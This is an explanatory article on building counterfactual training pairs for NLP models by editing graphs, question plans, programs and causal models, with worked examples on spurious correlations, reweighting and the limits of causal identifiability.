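# Counterfactual training data made by editing graphs, programs and plans

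## What a counterfactual training pair is and how one is made

A counterfactual training pair consists of two texts that differ in one chosen respect, each with its correct label. The label is the output a model should give for the text, such as "positive" for a favourable film review or a number for a question that asks how many. Researchers add these pairs to a model's training data, hoping it will learn which part of a text determines the label and which parts are merely correlated with it. For example, a review that complains of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gives 3 stars can be paired with the same review edited to say "wildest" and give 8 stars.

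People wrote the first large collections of pairs by hand, and much of the later work has tried to automate this. In one approach, a program turns the text into an explicit structure (a graph, a list of steps or a set of variables), changes one element, and generates new text from the result. The structure is called an *intermediate representation*. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one of its elements that leaves everything the change does not affect as it was. *Regeneration* is the step back into natural language. An *unintended change* is any difference between the two texts that the intervention did not require.

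### Spurious features and editing by hand

A classifier learns whatever correlates with the label in its training data, relevant or not. In a standard collection of IMDb film reviews, the word "horror" correlates with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones, so a simple classifier gives both words heavy weight, even though a horror film can be excellent. A feature that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it is called *spurious*.

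In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried to break such links by editing reviews. They paid crowd workers to revise each review so that the opposite label applied and the text stayed coherent, without making unnecessary changes. The word "horror" usually appears in both versions, and because their labels differ, it doesn't help predict the label within the pair. Workers spent about five minutes on each review and earned $0.65 per revision. The whole study, including a second task, cost $10,778.

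A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80% of the original test reviews right but only 51% of the revised ones, which is about chance. Adding the revised reviews to its training data raised those scores to 84% and 87%. Doubling the number of original reviews instead left it at 54% on the revised test, so the gain did not come from the amount of data alone. BERT, an early pretrained language model, scored 87% and 82% without training on any revised reviews, because broader pretraining had already removed much of the weakness that the edits repaired. These results are from 2019, and the BERT scores are a reason not to assume that the linear classifier's results apply to the models of 2026.

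The second task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. A classifier given only the hypotheses got 69% right on the standard dataset, SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets about 35%. The relation can't be judged from one sentence alone, so the hypotheses must have contained other clues to the label. Edited pairs put the same hypothesis next to different premises with different labels, so those clues no longer predict the label.

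However, even careful people do not produce a clean "minimal edit". Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers, and the places the two changed overlapped by only about a quarter, and by less for longer reviews. BERT could also learn to tell revised reviews from original ones 77% of the time, against 50% for chance. The workers had left traces, which are unintended changes in the sense defined above.

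Test sets can be made in the same way. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to take examples from ten existing test sets and alter each one slightly, usually so that its correct label changed. The altered examples around one original form a *contrast set*. Formally, this is a sample of labelled inputs x′ within some small distance of the original x, though in practice the experts judged what was close enough. A model is *consistent* on a contrast set only if it gets every example right, including the original. On DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic and sorting, a leading model of the time scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the altered ones, and was consistent on 39% of the sets. People did about as well on altered film reviews as on the originals (93.9% against 94.3%), but they scored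 nearly seven points lower on the altered version of one reading test, so some of the altered material was probably harder or noisier.

The edits in a contrast set change the correct answer, whereas an adversarial example changes the model's answer while the correct one stays the same. Changing the correct answer is difficult to automate. For a typical dataset, experts spent one to three minutes on each example, and they had to know the new label. Any automatic method has to address an objection from Gardner and colleagues, who doubted that rules could make such edits because a method that changes the correct answer usually "presupposes a model that can already perform the intended task".

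### Three ways to make pairs by machine

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, collected 66 studies of how to generate textual counterfactuals by hand or by machine. They define a counterfactual c as the text nearest to the original that a given model f puts into a different class y′, so that f(c) = y′. This definition works for explaining f's behaviour, but it is too weak for training data, because f may be wrong about the new text. Training data needs high *label validity*, the share of generated examples whose assigned label or answer is correct.

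*Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2021) turns the question "Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric?" into a question about the number of years between the two foundings. If, for example, Hughes-Donahue Gallery was founded in 1971 and Art Euphoric in 1984, the answer should change from "Hughes-Donahue Gallery" to 13.

A *token edit* changes the words of the text directly. Kaushik and colleagues describe a 2018 program by Lu and colleagues that swapped gendered words, for example changing "he" to "she" in a sentence about a doctor who ran because he was late. On the gallery question, a token edit can replace "first" with "last", which makes a good counterfactual pair whose new answer is the other gallery. But a token edit cannot easily produce the question about years. Replacing "which gallery" with "how many years" yields "How many years was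 founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric?", which is ungrammatical. Fixing it requires removing "or", moving one gallery into its own clause, and adding a word such as "after" or "between". Even a rule that did all this would not supply the answer, because the old answer is a name and the new one is a number that does not appear in the question and may not appear in the source passage.

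*Free rewriting* means asking a language model to change the text in a given respect, with no explicit structure in between. An early example is Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, who used GPT-3 on natural language inference. Their program split the premise into phrases, blanked out one phrase at a time, and asked GPT-3 to fill the gap so that a chosen new label would hold. (A parser found the phrases, but nothing represented their meaning.) Since no one could know in advance which phrase would do the trick, the program tried them all and generated far more than it needed. A second model, already good at the task, then scored each result by how far the probability of the new label had risen:

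p(new label | new premise, hypothesis) − p(new label | old premise, hypothesis)

It kept the examples with a large rise. Crowd workers who saw only the new sentence pairs agreed with the intended label 83.1% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the pairs Kaushik's workers had written by hand. The near-tie reflects the task as well as GPT-3, because people disagree over these labels often enough that no method was going to score close to 100%. Smaller models trained with the generated data gained about 6 points on average across seven robustness tests.

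Free rewriting remains in use. *COFFEQA* (2026) gives a model a question, a passage and a new target answer, and prompts it to change the passage just enough to support the new answer while keeping everything else "exactly the same". How much of the rest stays the same depends on how well the model follows the request. *iFlip* (2026) gives the model feedback on its attempt and has it try again over several rounds. This nearly doubled the share of rewrites that flipped the label compared with single-pass prompting, but also led to more edits.

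A current model could easily reword the gallery question, but that model or another would then have to read the passage and work out the answer to the new question. There would also be no record of what the rewording was meant to keep unchanged.

The remaining way is to edit an intermediate representation, here a plan for answering the question. The original plan has three steps:

1. When was Hughes-Donahue Gallery founded?
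2. When was Art Euphoric founded?
3. Which was first of #1 and #2?

The intervention changes only step 3, replacing it with "the difference of #1 and #2". A language model then generates a question from the new plan: "How many years after Hughes-Donahue Gallery was founded was Art Euphoric founded?" Almost every part of the question has changed, even though only one step of the plan is different. The plan also shows how to get the answer, which is to look up two dates, as before, and subtract. A model still has to read the dates out of the passage, so the objection about needing a model that can do the task still partly applies. But finding a founding date is easier than answering the whole question, and the subtraction is ordinary arithmetic.

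The regenerated question adds an assumption that is not in the plan. "The difference of #1 and #2" doesn't specify which gallery came first, but "how many years after" implies that Hughes-Donahue did. If it had come second, the question would have a false premise that did not come from the intervention. Geva and colleagues had crowd workers check samples of their output, and the workers accepted 84.5% of the sampled changes to the last step for one dataset and 55.1% for another.

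### What the representation can be

The choice of representation decides which changes are easy to make. These are the main kinds, with a small intervention on each.

| Representation | What it holds | Example of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) | A graph of events and things, joined by their roles | In the graph for "The boy wants to go", attach a negation to *want* ("does not want to go") or to *go* ("wants not to go") |
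| Question decomposition | The ordered steps that lead to an answer | Replace "which was first" with "the difference" |
| Fact triples | Statements in the form subject, relation, object | (bridge, opened in, 1932) becomes (bridge, opened in, 1952) |
| Programs and logical forms | Instructions or formulas that a computer can execute | In the code that draws a bar chart, raise one bar from 9 to 19, so that a different bar is the tallest |
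| Dialogue state | A user's requests so far, as slots and values | Drop (food, British) and add (people, 8) |
| Scene graph | The objects in an image, with their attributes and relations | Ask about a wall near the puddle instead of the fence that the graph records there |
| Causal variables | Quantities, each with the causes that determine it | Raise an applicant's income and recompute the loan decision, leaving the applicant's name alone |

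In the negation example, inserting "not" into the sentence is a token edit, but editing the graph also requires deciding what the "not" applies to. AMR graphs are also designed to ignore wording, so two sentences with the same meaning should get the same graph. An edit to the graph therefore changes only the meaning, and the regenerated sentence may be phrased differently from the original.

Question decompositions are closer to ordinary language. *Break It Down*, the 2020 dataset that introduced the format, contains more than 83,000 questions with their steps written out in English, and a fixed procedure can convert the steps into something resembling a database query. Programs are more formal still, and a computer can run the changed version. *Learning More from Less* (2026) applies the idea to charts. A language model modifies the plotting code, and the old and new charts form the pair,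 each with its question and answer.

Editing a dialogue state can produce examples that word swaps cannot. *CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that track what a customer wants from a booking service. Swapping "British" for another cuisine in the customer's sentence is a token edit and produces a usable example, but it can't produce a customer who mentions the cuisine and the size of the party together. Real customers surely do this, though it hardly ever happened in the dataset. The *CoCo* program dropped, added or changed slots in the dialogue state, then generated a new sentence from the result. The accuracy of systems from 2020 fell by as much as 30.8 points on the resulting dialogues, compared with at most 2 points on paraphrases of the original sentences.

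The last row of the table, the *structural causal model*, has the strictest meaning. It is a set of variables, each computed from its causes and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. It determines exactly what must and must not change after an intervention, whereas the other representations leave part of that to rules or judgement.

### The steps of the pipeline, and how each can fail

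Most systems of this kind follow six steps: they parse the text into the representation, intervene on it, work out the consequences, regenerate the text, compute the new label, and filter the results. Some merge two of these steps.

Parsing is the first step, so its errors can affect every later one. Systems that begin by labelling who did what to whom typically use an automatic labeller. The labeller used in Tailor, a system described below, scored 86.5 out of 100 on its own benchmark.

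 A mistake at this stage is hard to spot later, because every following step treats the faulty structure as the truth about the text.

An edit can follow the rules of the representation and still make no sense in the world. In *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021) give the example of changing the year in a question about a football club's captain to 2050, which leaves the question grammatical but without an answer. Their method avoids this problem by first retrieving real passages that nearly answer the original question, then generating new questions to fit them. Li and colleagues instead kept a list of slots that can sensibly appear together, which takes less work.

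Working out the consequences means updating whatever depends on the changed element. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system built around this step. Turning the Spanish sentence "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) into one about a woman requires changing the article and both adjectives as well as the noun, which gives "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". The system changed the gender tag on the noun, used a probabilistic model of the sentence's grammatical tree to infer which other tags had to change, and then generated the new word forms. It found about 74% of the tags that needed changing in Spanish and about 62% in Hebrew. It handled phrases such as "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer) poorly, because the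 tree did not show that both nouns referred to the same person. Even so, the added sentences reduced gender stereotyping in the small language models of the time by a factor of 2.5 on average across four languages.

The regenerated text may not express the edited structure. *Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) generates sentences from codes that name the role of each phrase, such as agent, patient or place. Swapping agent and patient in "In the operating room, the doctor comforted the athlete" should make the athlete do the comforting. But in operating rooms, doctors comfort athletes more often than the reverse, and a generator with ordinary training may produce the likelier sentence regardless of the codes. Ross and colleagues therefore also trained their generator on sentences paired with the wrong codes, and penalized it for producing those sentences from those codes. The share of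 phrases with the requested role rose from 60% to 70%, by an automatic and rather noisy check. Despite the remaining errors, adding altered examples amounting to about 2% of the training set raised scores by 5.8 points on a test of whether inference models rely on superficial syntax. The generator was T5-base, a very small model by the standards of 2026, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of a current model, although the tendency to produce the likelier sentence is a more general hazard.

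The method's main advantage is that the label is computed from the structure, but errors in the structure can make the label wrong. In *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) changed questions about images and read the new answers off graphs that people had already made. For example, they changed "Is there a fence near the puddle?" to "Is there a wall near the puddle?" and labeled it "No" because the graph contained no wall. That label is wrong if the person who made the graph overlooked a wall near the puddle. Human annotators gave the expected answer to 72.3% of the changed questions and 76.6% of the originals, and Bitton and colleagues traced most of the gap to objects that appeared in the image or in the graph but not in both.

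The last step is a *filter*, an automatic check that discards examples that appear invalid. Some filters check that the new example is close to the original. *Learning More from Less*, for example, uses a language model to rate how similar the old and new charts look. Other filters check the label. Paranjape and colleagues ran six question-answering models over their generated questions and kept an example only if at least five gave the intended answer. This removed about 5% of the data and lowered the share of faulty examples from 30% to 25% in samples they inspected by hand. The improvement was probably small partly because the question generator and the six checkers were all versions of the same model, T5, trained on the same dataset, and such models tend to make the same mistakes. A stricter filter can also reject valid examples. In the DISCO study, Chen and colleagues suspected that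 many of the examples their filter rejected were valid counterfactuals.

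## Theory: what must stay fixed, and when a pair teaches the right feature

To filter out bad rewrites, someone must first decide what a good rewrite should keep. A review changed from negative to positive, for example, should obviously still be about the same film. It is harder to decide whether a medical note should still describe the same symptoms a week later if the patient had received a different treatment. Structural causal models give a precise way to answer such questions. They also help explain why counterfactual pairs improve a classifier, and why they sometimes don't.

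### Structural causal models and the three steps

A structural causal model has four parts, usually written ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. V holds the variables that the model explains, and U holds background variables, which come from outside it. F contains one function for each variable in V:

v = f(pa, u)

Here pa stands for the values of the variable's direct causes (its "parents"), and u for the background variables that also affect it. P(U) gives the probability of each state of the background. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graph contains less information than the model because it shows which variables enter each function but not the function itself.

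Suppose a reviewer's star rating equals the film's quality plus the reviewer's generosity, which averages zero across reviewers. A reviewer gave 7 stars to a film of quality 5. How many stars would the same reviewer have given it if its quality had been 3? The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a three-step method for answering such questions. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives a short introduction to it.

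1. **Abduction.** Infer the background from what actually happened. Seven stars for a film of quality 5 means a generosity of 2.
2. **Action.** Set the chosen variable to its new value, whatever would normally have determined it. The notation is do(quality = 3).
3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything downstream, using the background from step 1. The answer is 3 + 2 = 5 stars.

Films of quality 3 get 3 stars on average, but this reviewer is generous and would have given 5. Often the evidence fits several backgrounds. The first step then gives a probability for each background, and the last step gives a range of outcomes. Recent research on images, such as *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026), still uses these three steps.

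With text, the hard part is deciding what counts as background. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) treats the language model as the causal model, and the randomness in how it picks each word as the background. The method changes the model but keeps the same random draws, to see how the sentence would have come out. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) objects that this randomness has nothing to do with meaning. Its method infers the background from an abstract description of what the model did, then maps the result back to words. The same reasoning favours an intermediate representation for training pairs, because the pair should usually keep a fact or an opinion fixed, and seldom a particular choice of words.

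### Counterfactuals and conditioning

Philosophers have long used President Kennedy's assassination to distinguish two kinds of "if". *CoBe*, a 2026 benchmark for counterfactual text editing by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, applies the example to rewriting. The original text states that Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and that Lee Harvey Oswald shot him, probably acting alone.

If Oswald *did not* shoot Kennedy, then someone else did, because Kennedy died. This is conditioning: among all the situations in which Kennedy died and Oswald didn't shoot, find the likeliest. If Oswald *had not* shot Kennedy, however, Kennedy would have survived the day. This is a counterfactual, and the three steps lead to it directly. Abduction establishes that there was no second gunman. Action stops Oswald from shooting. Prediction then recomputes Kennedy's fate with no one shooting at all. In symbols, with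 A for "Oswald shoots", C for "someone else shoots", D for "Kennedy dies" and T for the text, conditioning samples from

P(T | A = 0, D = 1)

and the counterfactual samples from

P(T with A set to 0 | A = 1, C = 0, D = 1)

The second expression keeps the facts of the original case, including the ones that conflict with the change.

An edit must therefore allow changes to anything downstream of the intervention and keep everything else fixed. In another example from Raghavan and colleagues, a surgeon sees a clear fracture on a scan and schedules an operation, and the model is asked to rewrite the story as if he had recommended physiotherapy. The fracture came before the decision, so it has to stay. The staff's reaction came afterwards and may well change, since recommending physiotherapy for a broken femur should alarm some of them. Claude Opus 4.7 removed the fracture instead. It was one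 of three frontier models that averaged 54% on the benchmark in early 2026.

That mistake produced a sensible story. Patients who get physiotherapy usually don't have a broken femur, and a language model learns such correlations from its training text. The correct counterfactual is stranger, so a filter that keeps the most natural-sounding rewrites could discard it and keep the incorrect version.

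### How a pair breaks a correlation

The same distinction determines whether a set of pairs removes a spurious feature from the training data. Suppose the data contains 100 reviews of horror films, 90 of them negative, and 100 reviews of comedies, 90 of them positive. A classifier can then guess "negative" whenever the word "horror" appears and be right 90% of the time.

If we pair each review with a rewrite that flips its opinion but keeps its genre, the 90 negative horror reviews yield 90 positive ones, and the 10 positive ones yield 10 negative ones. Of the 200 horror reviews, 100 are now negative, so the word "horror" no longer helps predict the label. The same would happen from any starting imbalance. Each pair has one review with each label, so a feature that stays the same within every pair ends up evenly split between the labels.

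Suppose instead that the rewriter sometimes changes the genre as well as the sentiment. It turns the film into a comedy in 20% of the negative horror reviews it makes positive, and into a horror film in 20% of the positive comedy reviews it makes negative. Unusual reviews, such as positive reviews of horror films, keep their genre when rewritten. Of the 90 positive rewrites that should have been about horror films, 18 are now about comedies, and 18 negative rewrites that should have been about comedies are now about horror films. The horror group has 90 + 10 + 18 = 118 negative reviews and 10 + 72 = 82 positive ones, so the probability that a horror review is negative is 118/200 = 0.59.

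In the extreme case, pure conditioning, the rewriter ignores the original and writes a new review with the requested label, choosing each genre as often as it occurs with that label. It produces 100 negative reviews, 90 of them about horror films, and 100 positive ones, 10 of them about horror films.

| What the rewriter does | Negative horror reviews | Positive horror reviews | Probability that a horror review is negative |
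|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original data) | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Flips the opinion, keeps the genre | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Lets the genre drift in 20% of typical reviews | 118 | 82 | 0.59 |
| Writes a new review to fit the label | 180 | 20 | 0.90 |

The last row has twice as much data as the first but exactly the same correlation. Every label in the table is correct, so a filter that checks only label validity would accept all of these rewrites. Catching the drift takes a separate check on whether the genre stayed the same.

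One way to prevent drift is to forbid the rewriter from changing the spurious feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) does this for natural language inference by prompting a language model to make a small edit to the premise and leave the hypothesis, which contains the spurious clues, unchanged. This works only if the model follows the instruction and the new labels are correct.

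### When the generator's style predicts the label

Even a rewriter that never drifts leaves traces of its own style. Suppose a team is short of positive examples, so it generates positive versions of only the negative reviews. The horror group then looks fairly balanced, with 90 negative reviews and 100 positive ones, but all of the generated reviews are positive. Any habit of the generator, such as a phrase it overuses or unusually tidy punctuation, is now a reliable sign of a positive review, and a classifier can learn that habit instead of the opinion.

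Regenerating both classes removes this clue but leaves a subtler one. In the full set of perfect pairs, the horror reviews that people wrote are still 90% negative and the regenerated ones are 90% positive, so the balance is 50% only when the two are combined. A classifier that can tell the styles apart could still rely on genre, treating horror as a sign of a negative review in human text and of a positive review in generated text. This is plausible, since BERT could usually tell even crowd workers' revisions from the originals.

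If a pipeline has an intermediate representation, a simple remedy is to convert each original into a structure, regenerate the text from it without an intervention, and train on that version instead of the original. Both texts in a pair then come from the same generator, and genre is balanced within that generator's style. However, the training set no longer contains any human writing, which may cause other problems.

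Style can also predict the label in data written entirely by people. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) describes hospitals that send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers. Each caregiver has a way of writing notes, so a classifier can learn to guess the diagnosis by recognising who wrote the note. It then does badly at a hospital with different staff.

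### The case for edited data

The arithmetic above shows what happens to the data. Why a classifier would lean on a spurious feature in the first place, when the real one is also available, is a separate matter. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied it with a small linear model. A hidden common cause z affects both a causal feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂, and only x₁ affects the label y:

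x₁ = bz + noise

x₂ = cz + noise

y = ax₁ + noise

If x₁ is measured exactly, the regression gives x₂ no weight. If x₁ is measured with error, x₂ helps, because it carries information about z and so about the true x₁. For instance, if a, b and c are all 1 and every noise term, including the measurement error, has variance 1, the regression gives x₁ a weight of 0.6 and x₂ a weight of 0.2. As the measurement error grows, the weight on x₁ falls towards zero and the weight on x₂ rises towards 0.5.

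Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents a film review imperfectly, which has an effect similar to measurement error. Editing the review is like setting x₁ by hand, which cuts the link between x₁ and z. After that, x₂ contains no information about x₁ or y, and the regression ignores it however poorly x₁ is measured. They also consider the reverse direction, in which the reviewer's opinion causes the words. In that case, a classifier uses the spurious feature even without measurement error, and the human editor acts as a simulator, writing the review the reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion.

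If the words that editors change are the causal ones, the model implies that replacing them with random words in the training data should lower accuracy most on unfamiliar kinds of text, and that replacing the other words should do much less harm. For a linear classifier trained on film reviews, replacing the edited words lowered the score by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp reviews of local businesses. Replacing the other words lowered the film review score by about 10 points but raised the Yelp score by 1.5. BERT lost 31.4 points on Yelp when the edited words were replaced and 13.6 when the other words were. The pattern did not appear when an automatic method chose the "important" words. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative, and a linear model with two features is far simpler than a paragraph of English.

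They also tried replacing the human editors with four style-transfer systems from 2017 to 2020, which turned positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa. On Yelp, the linear classifier scored 85.6% with human edits, 81.9% with the same amount of ordinary data, and between 67.8% and 81.3% with the machine rewrites. All four systems were worse than collecting more reviews. They were primitive by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence about what a current language model would achieve, but it shows that flipping the label doesn't by itself make a rewrite more useful than another ordinary review.

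A sceptic might ask why anyone should generate text at all, when reweighting can remove the same correlation. This gives each training example the weight

w = P(y) P(c) / P(y, c)

where y is the label and c the spurious feature. In the film example, each of the 10 negative comedy reviews gets a weight of 5, and each of the 90 negative horror reviews a weight of about 0.56. Both groups then count as 50 reviews. No generator is involved, so nothing can drift.

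The drawback is that 10 reviews must represent all negative reviews of comedies. The 200 weighted reviews are equivalent to only 72 equally weighted ones, by a standard measure of effective sample size (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights). If the original split had been 99 to 1 instead of 90 to 10, they would be equivalent to about 8.

Feder and colleagues turn this into a formal comparison. Their method keeps the label and changes the spurious feature, producing a version of each patient's note in the style of every caregiver. (In the film example, this would mean turning each horror review into a comedy review with the same opinion, which also gives 100 out of 200.) The bound they derive for a classifier trained on N such examples is, in outline:

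true error ≤ training error + √(log(1/δ)/N) + average distance between generated and true counterfactuals + λ

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The last term, λ, measures how much worse the best classifier for the generated data is than the best one for the true counterfactuals, and it vanishes as the generated texts improve. For reweighting, the corresponding sampling term also grows with the strength of the correlation between label and spurious feature. Augmentation avoids that growth, but every flaw in the generator adds error. Unlike sampling error, this error does not shrink as the dataset grows, so the 0.59 in the table would be the same with a million reviews.

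The result therefore depends on the quality of the rewrites. Feder and colleagues show how a rewrite can go wrong with the example of a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings. A model that learns this caregiver's "style" from the notes alone may invent high readings for a patient who never had any, which is another case of conditioning. To prevent this, they give the model data from the patient's file, such as medications and laboratory results, and match patients who were similar before different caregivers wrote about them.

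On notes from hospitals outside the training data, the method raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 over a classifier trained on the original notes. The source of the gain is clearer in an experiment with restaurant reviews. Feder and colleagues selected the training reviews so that mentioning the food correlated with the rating, then tested on reviews without that correlation. The ordinary classifier scored 64%, one trained with reweighting scored 68%, and one trained with their matched rewrites scored 75%. Adding examples that a language model generated without matching lowered the score to 62%.

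### Edits that cover too few features

Pairs can also fail in a less visible way, even if every rewrite is perfect. A text usually contains several features that properly determine its label, and an edit tends to change only one of them. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a premise about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" produces a contradiction, and so a good counterfactual pair. But the word "two" appears in both versions with different labels, just as "horror" did in the film reviews, so a simple classifier will learn to ignore numbers. It will then miss the contradiction when a later example has three children.

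Training on pairs teaches a model to ignore whatever stays fixed, including any real feature the editor happened to leave alone. Joshi and He prove a version of this for a linear model. Edits that change all the real features recover the ideal classifier, which ignores spurious features, but edits that change only some of the real features can leave the classifier worse than no edits would. In the case they work out, this happens when the edited features account for less than about 77% of the real signal (measured as the squared length of the mean feature vector). The exact figure depends on the toy model's assumptions, but the danger isn't confined to extreme cases.

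Their experiments with RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, support this. They sorted crowd workers' edits by type and trained the model on 700 pairs of one type at a time. Training on insertions gave 79% accuracy on other insertions, but only 55% on edits that added or removed a negation. Training on the same number of ordinary examples gave 69% on those negation edits. Mixing more types of edit into a training set of fixed size improved accuracy on MNLI, a collection of inference examples from more varied sources.

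Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had already made the most direct comparison of edited and ordinary data, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa either on the 8,300 original and edited inference examples from the first crowdsourced collection or on 8,300 ordinary examples from the same source dataset. The two models did about equally well on MNLI. Training on the combined set did beat training on its 1,700 originals alone, but adding almost any 6,600 examples would have helped too. The combined set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences against 60,200 in the ordinary set. If editing an example takes a worker as long as writing a new one, as another study had found, there was no obvious reason to pay for edits.

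On one test, models trained on edited data did worse than models trained on ordinary data or on the originals alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning. Joshi and He later found a likely cause. Workers who need a contradiction often just insert a "not", so although the editing removed some spurious features, it strengthened the spurious link between negation and contradiction that was already in the originals.

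These findings suggest that minimal edits have a drawback. Small edits keep spurious features fixed, which is the point of a pair, but they also keep many real features fixed and encourage workers to repeat the same few kinds of change. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) allowed looser and richer rewrites of film reviews, and training on them worked better than training on crowd workers' minimal edits on most out-of-domain tests. Adding more counterfactuals doesn't make up for a lack of variety, either. In *CREST* (2023), which generates counterfactuals automatically, adding valid rewrites equal to 4% of a film-review dataset helped on every out-of-domain test. When the rewrites equalled 85% of the dataset, accuracy on those tests began to fall, although it rose again when every training example had a counterfactual.

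Better pretrained models may gain less from edited data. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI when trained on the edited inference data and 59.7% when trained on ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8%, respectively. Two small models from 2018 and 2019 are weak evidence of a trend, and their results don't show how a model from 2026 would respond. The logic about unedited features applies at any size, but a large model may already have learned in pretraining that the number of children matters, and training on a few thousand pairs may not undo that.

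An explicit representation makes it possible to count which elements the edits have covered. A program can list every element of a plan or graph and intervene on each in turn, whereas a crowd worker would keep adding "not". This only helps if the parser captured the features that matter, because the program can't edit features missing from the representation.

### Guessing the background

*Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows how abduction can also go wrong. The task is to predict whether a product review is helpful. Whether the reviewer liked the product is a spurious feature, so a good classifier should give the same answer for the review that the same person would have written if they had felt the opposite way.

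In the example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward. They write in a positive tone if they like the product and in a negative tone if they don't. The other 10% are sarcastic, and write in a positive tone if they dislike the product and in a neutral tone if they like it. A review with a positive tone could therefore come from either type. If the reviewer had felt the opposite about the product, the tone would have been negative from a straightforward reviewer and neutral from a sarcastic one.

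An annotator or a language model that reads the positive review will normally assume that the writer liked the product, and will produce only the negative version. That guess is right nine times out of ten, but the data never pairs this review with its neutral version, so nothing stops the classifier from treating neutral reviews differently. Mouli and colleagues prove that, in general, data from a rewriter that always picks the likeliest context enforces a weaker requirement than the counterfactual definition does. More data from such a rewriter won't help, because it always omits the rarer reading. They propose sampling contexts in proportion to their probability, or going through all the likely ones.

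A pipeline that keeps only the parser's best analysis of each sentence has the same weakness. It could keep several analyses and intervene on each, but it would then have to generate more examples and filter out more errors.

### What a causal graph settles

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that any number of labeled images is almost never enough to determine the counterfactual, and that adding the correct causal graph doesn't determine it either.

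One of their examples concerns photographs of faces with labels for age, gender and grey hair. In the data, 40% of old people have grey hair and 20% of young people do. Take a picture of a young man without grey hair and make him old. How likely is he to have grey hair now? At least three causal models fit the data perfectly:

- Age affects hair, and the chance of going grey when old has nothing to do with being grey when young. The answer is 0.40.
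- A hidden factor affects both age and hair, and age itself does nothing. Changing the man's age leaves his hair alone, and the answer is 0.
- Age affects hair, but only in one direction. A fifth of people are grey at any age, and growing old turns a quarter of the rest. The answer is 0.25.

A causal graph with an arrow from age to hair and no hidden common cause rules out the second model. It doesn't distinguish the first from the third, which have the same arrows but different functions, but it does limit the answer. Of every 100 people, 80 would not be grey when young and 40 would be grey when old. The number who would be grey only when old must be between 20 and 40, so the probability for our young man is between 0.25 and 0.50.

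Any feature that is not downstream of the change in the graph must stay exactly as it was. Age doesn't cause gender, so a man must remain a man when he gets older, even if the old people in the dataset are mostly women. Pan and Bareinboim build their practical method on this rule. The user names the features that matter, and the method keeps those features' probabilities within the bounds that the data and the graph allow.

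Features without labels get no such protection. Suppose that half the people in the photographs are smiling, at every age. Smiling might be unrelated to age, or ageing might turn every smile into a frown and every frown into a smile. Both would produce the same photographs, but in the second case every edit to a person's age should also flip their expression. Only background knowledge rules out the second possibility, because the data fit both. A convincing result also doesn't prove that a system has found the right counterfactual. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) presents an image editor that recovers its originals well, but cautions that good recovery does not "imply a formal identifiability guarantee".

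These theorems are about images, and they assume that anyone can identify the labelled features in a picture without error. Text is unlikely to be easier, because the grey-hair argument does not depend on pixels and a text such as a sarcastic review may not even reveal its author's opinion. One way to avoid this problem is to write the causal model first and generate the texts from it, so that the model determines the right answer.

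The kind of graph a pipeline uses also matters. A meaning graph records who did what to whom, and a question plan records which step uses which result, but neither records what would have happened if someone had acted differently. If an editor changes "the surgeon operated" to "the surgeon recommended physiotherapy" in a meaning graph, the fracture and the staff's untroubled reaction will both stay, because they are separate parts of the graph. Unlike the fracture, the reaction is downstream of the surgeon's action and ought to be reconsidered. Only causal arrows would show this difference, and a person or a model has to supply them.

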